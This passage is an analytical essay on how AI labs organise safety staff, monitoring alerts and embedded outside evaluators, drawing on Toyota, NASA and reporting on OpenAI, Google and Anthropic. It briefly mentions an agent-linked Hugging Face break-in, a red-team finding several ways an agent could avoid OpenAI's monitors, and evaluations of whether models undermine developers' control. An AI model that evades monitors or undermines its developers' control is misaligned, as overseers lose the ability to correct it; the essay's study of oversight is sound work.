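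Checking all 101 alerts would take about 50 hours of work a day. More staff would help, and software could also do the first checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of any human response, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. Such layers reduce the number of alerts people see, but each can also discard an alert about a real problem. If each of four layers kept 95 per cent of the real problems and their errors were independent, about 81 per cent would reach a person (0.95⁴).

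Before the incident, the volume of alerts about OpenAI's coding agents was manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor had examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and no real session reached the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, to show how many planted problems the monitor and the responders catch. The monitoring did not cover the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the low volume of alerts doesn't show that there was little to find.

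With the selective monitor, if staff could dismiss nine of the day's 11 alerts before the half-hour deadline, the rule would pause two sessions a day. Pausing a short test does little harm, but when the session is a large training run, someone still checking an alert at the 29th minute will be tempted to call it false. A second person could recheck a sample of dismissed alerts the next day, starting with those dismissed just before the deadline.

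### Letting anyone stop the line

Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example of giving ordinary workers the power to stop production. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes over. If they can't resolve it before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. Most pulls don't stop the line, and the worker doesn't have to prove the fault is serious before asking for help.

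OpenAI's 30-minute rule also allows a short period for checking and requires a stop if the doubt remains. The main difference is that anyone on the assembly line can start the check, whereas under OpenAI's published rule an automated alert starts it, and the staff who receive the alert choose whether to end the experiment. If the team in May had been able to start the same 30 minutes by reporting what it had seen, somebody would have had to explain the behaviour or pause the run.

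The comparison is imperfect because a team leader can see a loose bolt and usually tell within a minute whether it matters, while working out why a model behaves strangely may take days. Pauses would therefore last longer and cost more. They would waste computing time but not destroy the work, since trainers can resume from a saved snapshot. Waiting to pause can be far more expensive. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because of the incident and the company's concerns about its next models.

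A formal right to speak up isn't enough if people don't expect anyone to act on what they say. NASA had posters telling staff, "If it's not safe, say so," and Rocha quoted them in the e-mail he never sent.

These alarms would probably miss the kind of problem the clinician would report. Suppose she reads answers from a snapshot taken partway through the training run that includes her correction, and finds that the model has started praising users for skipping dinner. No agent has crossed a boundary, and the monitors don't check for bad advice about food. She needs a phone number to call, and the person who answers needs the authority to hold the run at its last good snapshot while a trainer checks the reward signal.

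## Where experts and safety staff sit in the organisation

If the person who answers the clinician's call about skipped dinners reports to the head of post-training, they probably know which reward signal to check, but pausing the run would delay their own team's work. If they report to the head of a separate safety department, they can more easily insist on a pause, but they may spend the afternoon finding out which run produced the snapshot.

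Labs have tried four ways of placing experts and safety staff, often more than one at a time.

| Arrangement | How it moves knowledge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team | It gathers reports from the whole company and takes objections to senior leaders | It hears about faults late, and leaders can ignore or close it |
| Experts in the training teams | They see data and reward signals while trainers are still choosing them | They come to share the team's goals, and their manager wants the model finished |
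| Safety under the head of research | One executive can order a change in training or hold a release | That executive settles conflicts between safety and speed, and nobody else hears of them |
| Outsiders working inside the lab | They read internal records and report to the company and the public | The lab decides what they see and can end the arrangement |

### Distance between desks

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT, spent years asking engineers and scientists whom they talked to about technical matters and comparing their answers with the distance between their desks. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), he reported that the chance of two people talking at least once a week fell steeply over the first few metres and was close to its lowest level by about 30 metres. Members of the same group talked more at any distance, but the chance fell with distance for them too.

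Managers may seat people together because they already need to talk, so Allen's curve doesn't prove that moving a desk changes anything. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) has better evidence. Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move, with limited choice about where they went. Laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Neighbours that were separated did not collaborate any less afterwards.

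Neighbouring laboratories also grew more alike in the topics they studied and the papers they cited. This may not harm physicists, but it could be a problem for clinicians in AI labs, who are hired because they notice different things from the trainers.

Seating the right people together is different from removing walls. Bernstein and Turban (2018) tracked staff at two large companies that moved to open-plan offices and found that face-to-face contact fell by roughly 70 per cent and people sent more electronic messages instead. Messages don't fully replace working in the same building. Yang and colleagues (2022) examined the communications of about 61,000 Microsoft employees and estimated that company-wide remote work cut the share of collaboration time spent with other groups by about a quarter.

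All these studies measure contact or joint work, not whether a warning changed a decision. They still support giving the clinician a desk among the trainers on the day she comes in, which is easy to do.

### Who has the bargaining power

People on the same team can still fail to reach each other. For *More Engineering, No Silos* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations building products with machine learning. One eight-person team making a health product had a single data scientist, who felt somewhat isolated.

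Fourteen of the organisations built a model first and a product around it later. Twelve added a model to an existing product, and two developed both in parallel. Those two reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In the other organisations, the order of work affected who had a say. Teams that developed the product first often chose the data and made promises without consulting the people who would build the model. One project manager wanted to claim that a system would have no false positives. When the model was developed first, its builders tended to neglect what users needed from the rest of the product. In both cases, the requirements given to model teams seldom went beyond accuracy and data security, and only two participants from those teams had received any about fairness.

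Access to experts also depended on bargaining power. Model teams that got their data from a product team often couldn't reach anyone who understood the data. One participant wanted a week or two with one knowledgeable person, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". Teams that could hire their own data collectors were noticeably happier, but they often gave vague instructions, and labelling companies working from the same specification disagreed widely.

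Nahar and colleagues interviewed few managers and no clients. Most of their interviewees worked outside the biggest technology companies, and the interviews took place before labs were training chat models on today's scale. The main roles they covered were software engineers and data scientists, with no safety staff among them. Their finding that a model team works on the qualities someone has the power to ask for probably still applies to AI labs. If nobody can require the trainers to improve how a model responds to hints of purging, that work depends on the trainers' interest, even when a clinician sits next to them.

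### A separate team

OpenAI has set up several teams to think about the dangers of advanced AI, and none has lasted long. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company announced its Superalignment team in 2023, pledged it 20 per cent of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left. OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October. Mission Alignment, a successor to Superalignment, lasted 16 months, until February 2026.

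In August 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company and only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up". In October, Fortune reported that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. A safety team that controls neither the schedule nor its own budget can be formally independent and still have no time to find problems. Such a team is also easy to remove, as when Microsoft cut back its Ethics and Society team and then closed it.

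One advantage of separation was that somebody senior heard both sides. Fortune also reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. These accounts come largely from people who left or spoke anonymously, so they probably give more attention to the arguments the safety staff lost.

#### NASA's technical authority

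After Columbia, the accident board recommended a separate authority with much more power than any of these teams. It would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The manager of Challenger's boosters waived the restriction on his own boosters six times, which he could not have done if such an authority had existed.

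NASA set up a less separate arrangement. It first appointed senior engineers as "warrant holders", who each had authority over a technical subject and answered to the agency's chief engineer. Within a couple of years, it moved that authority into the engineering organisations of its field centres. In the version that followed, engineers, safety specialists and medical staff work alongside a project but don't depend on it for their funding. If they disagree with the project's manager, they can take the dispute up their own reporting chain, ultimately to NASA's administrator.

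In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but didn't fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July.

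A safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But unlike the senior managers of Challenger's launch, he made his decision after hearing the objection from the people who held it. The case is weaker evidence about junior staff, because Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people at NASA. An engineer in Rodney Rocha's position would still have needed one of them to take up his request for photographs.

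### Experts in the training teams

Twice in 2024, Google moved staff closer to the people who train its models. In April, two months after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, transferred the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other staff who worked on responsibility joined a central trust and safety team, so Google was using two of the four arrangements at once.

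In October, the team behind the Gemini app also joined DeepMind. Pichai expected this to improve feedback loops and get new models into the app faster. Both effects are plausible, but they can conflict. People who hear from users can reach trainers more easily, but faster releases leave less time for anybody to object. Pichai's announcements describe his hopes and aren't evidence that corrections later reached training sooner.

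OpenAI did something similar with its Model Behavior team, whose members had thought the flattering GPT-4o update felt off in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, published that September, describes an August memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the team of roughly 14 researchers would join the larger Post Training team and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. Joanne Jang, who had founded Model Behavior, left the team to start another research group at OpenAI.

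The events of April made a good case for the move. Inside Post Training, the team's members could have questioned the thumbs-up reward signal before anyone used it, instead of objecting to a finished candidate. Chen later gave the Financial Times a similar reason for combining research with deployment more generally. According to Dataconomy, he said it speeds up "feedback, learning cycles, and rigor".

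The risk is that the team's job changes. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* job advertisement places a Personality and Model Behavior team in a group called Personal AGI, under post-training. It mentions emotional intelligence and thoughtful interaction, but also says the team is particularly interested in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave and in models that feel "uniquely tailored" to each of them. A researcher with that goal may find it harder to argue against a personality that users love.

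A job advertisement is weak evidence of what a team does day to day, and the flattery scores don't resolve the question either. The scores fell sharply with GPT-5, but OpenAI released that model in the same month as the memo, too early for the merger to have caused the improvement.

### Safety under the head of research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

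Chen said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also told Wired, in remarks that Gizmodo reprinted, that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had made coordination on safety harder than ever.

Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* noted that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. If Glaese and Jain disagree about whether to hold back a model, the decision goes to Chen, who is also responsible for getting research done.

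Chen's remark about faster training supports both sides. A three-week test is little use to a team that learns about a model two weeks before launch, so safety staff have to start earlier. But an independent team is also supposed to resist the pressure of a short release cycle. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had restructured to release products faster.

The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in are some of the best evidence for Chen's argument. The leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of what other staff had seen before the merger. A shared manager might have helped, but a rule about whom to tell might also have helped, without any change to the organisation chart.

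#### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial and acknowledged that it should have asked the company for comment first.

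The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects. OpenAI likewise said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI. It remains in dispute whether specialists with a common manager still make up a team.

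Knowing who compares their findings is more useful. A model that falls just short of the thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement might be more dangerous than either result suggests. Jain could make that comparison if she has the time and the authority to act on it.

The Next Web also gives a reason to spread the work out, because warnings can go to a central team "to be filed rather than acted on". OpenAI did slow down its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so somebody there could still stop a model. But that threshold had been written down in advance, which made it much easier to defend than a clinician's objection to a tone of voice.

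Reorganising also disrupts contacts between staff, whichever arrangement a lab chooses. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior people in safety, ethics or alignment who had recently left, including Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. When such people leave, their colleagues no longer know whom to call, and a new reporting line doesn't fix that.

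### Outsiders working inside the lab

For most of the history of chat models, outside testers received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can discover these procedures by sending the model questions.

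A trial at OpenAI supports this. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested the company's monitoring for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways an agent could avoid it, and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though it may have already planned to, because it was also responding to the break-in.

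#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

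Two reviews that METR published on 5 November show how much reviewers can achieve with this kind of access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version METR was able to read. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen both versions could tell how much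 certainty the public wording had added, although nothing in it was false.

The other review shows the limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose this and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they still have to take on trust.

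In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to METR's closeness to AI companies. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few people, and Anthropic can revoke its access. Anthropic's comparison with examiners who work inside banks is weak here, because a bank can't revoke its examiners' access.

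METR's willingness to disagree in public is some evidence against capture. It does less to address the concern about authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run. The arrangement looks useful for passing on knowledge, but calling it a check implies authority that METR lacks.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The details below come from two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz's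 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Scale | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with extra limits on what staff tell it |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors | Its findings, under the common terms |
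| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture things like deception | Its findings, under the common terms |
| Goodfire | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The most important rule here is that Apollo can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

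Such a rule is defensible because employees can be wrong and may speak more freely if their remarks won't appear in a report. But much of what people know about a model's faults exists only in conversation. An outsider who had heard in April 2025 that GPT-4o felt slightly off might have found no document to support it.

Goodfire's arrangement is closest to the channel a clinician needs, because its findings go straight to researchers who can change the training. This also makes Goodfire more like a contractor than an independent assessor. METR's reviews mainly give the public information about the company, and the people training the models may learn little from them.

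None of the four pilots is about users with eating disorders, so the assessors could read every record of the training run and see nothing wrong with praise for skipping dinner. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made the general point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

### What closeness gains and what it costs

The best argument for moving experts closer to model developers is that most corrections don't require overcoming opposition. A trainer who learns in time that the model praises skipped meals will usually want to fix it. Distance makes it harder, day to day, for trainers to learn of such problems. The Dutch police's data scientists, for example, worked in another building and never learned that their crime maps had fallen out of use.

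The best argument for keeping experts and safety staff at a distance from model developers applies to the few cases in which a correction would delay a launch or lower a score. Robert Lund had already heard his engineers' case against launching Challenger when he decided as a manager rather than as an engineer the night before the launch, so more information wouldn't have helped him. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch has less reason to set engineering judgment aside.

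Some made-up numbers illustrate how the two arguments fit together. Suppose experts could recognise 100 faults in a lab's models in a year. Nobody would resist fixing 90 of them, but the other 10 are contested. A separate team learns of 40 per cent of the faults in time and wins 80 per cent of its disputes over fixing them. Experts in the training teams learn of 80 per cent in time but win 40 per cent of their disputes.

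| | Separate team | Experts in training teams | Close, with an independent right to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of a fault in time | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Win a contested argument | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Uncontested faults fixed, of 90 | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Contested faults fixed, of 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Total fixed | 39 | 75 | 78 |

Moving the experts nearly doubles the number of fixes, so a lab that counted fixes would call the move a success. But the number of contested faults fixed stays the same, because the experts hear about more of them and win a smaller share of the arguments. If they won only 20 per cent of their arguments, the lab would fix 1.6 contested faults, half as many as before the move, and total fixes would still be about 74. The contested faults may well be the worst ones, since people had a reason to leave them in.

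Separation doesn't guarantee the 80 per cent. The Model Behavior team was still outside Post Training when OpenAI overruled it, and NASA's separate safety staff stayed silent about Columbia. Organisations also need a decision-maker who is required to answer objections.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, would probably rank structure lower. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that going from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He also argued that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

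OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson is one person, and trial and error is also how deployment knowledge arises. But if he is right about the pace, safety staff will be short of time wherever they work in the organisation. His remedy is partly structural. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants, which have a regulator that can shut them down.

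### Arrangements that try to have both

NASA's later technical authority is the most developed attempt. A lab could copy its main features by seating an expert with the model trainers while a manager outside research sets her pay, reviews her work and hears her objections. The trainers' manager could overrule her only by taking the disagreement, including her objection in her own words, to someone above both of them. At OpenAI, that person would have to be above Chen, because he and everyone below him in that reporting line are responsible for research.

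Having two managers also causes problems. They may give her conflicting instructions, and trainers may stop inviting her to meetings if they see her as an inspector. NASA's version also relies on many written requirements, which let people tell when somebody is asking for an exception. A lab has far fewer written requirements for a model's manner.

Catalini found that university laboratories that had once been neighbours kept collaborating after they separated. This suggests that an AI lab might need to seat an expert with the trainers for only a few months before returning her to an independent team. She would still know whom to call and what a reward signal can do. The finding may not hold outside universities, however. Training methods also change quickly, so she would need to go back from time to time.

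A lab can also divide the job. Experts in the training teams would handle ordinary corrections, while a small separate group would maintain a few tests that a model has to pass and have the power to hold a release. The group would need to hear about a fault only when an expert had lost an argument over it, so experts would have to be able to contact the group without their manager's permission.

The lab could combine these arrangements for the clinician, who comes in one day a week. She would sit with the post-training team but have her contract with the separate group, which would decide whether to renew it.

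### How an outsider could tell what is failing

Customers and regulators can't observe a lab's internal conversations, but they can ask how it handled a handful of serious faults. For each one, the lab would state when an expert first noticed it, when a trainer heard about it, and what was decided and when.

| What to ask for | Sign that experts are too far away | Sign that they can't object |
|---|---|---|
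| When experts learned of a fault | After release, often from users or the press | During training, with no recorded objection |
| Objections in the past year | Many, but most came too late to change training | Hardly any |
| Changes that experts caused before release | Few | Many small ones, and none that delayed a launch |
| Who settled disagreements | Nobody, because the two sides rarely met | The manager responsible for the launch |

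The last two rows help to interpret a lack of formal objections from experts. Trainers may be fixing every problem early, or the experts may have stopped trying. If having experts close to trainers is working, the lab should be able to show the early fixes and at least an occasional delay.

A lack of objections is also weak evidence until a lab has launched many models. Suppose experts who pay attention and can speak freely would object to one model in eight, as in the invented release figures earlier. Over 12 launches, the number for which Robinson led the safety reports, there would still be a 20 per cent chance of no objections (0.875¹²). Over 24 launches, the chance would be about 4 per cent. A regulator who didn't want to wait could interview experts who had left the lab, provided it hadn't made them promise to keep quiet.

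The Next Web proposes watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. That would show whether the company is open about its decisions, but a company can announce a pause while quietly overruling other objections. A list of objections, naming who answered each one, would be harder to fake if the experts who raised them could check it.
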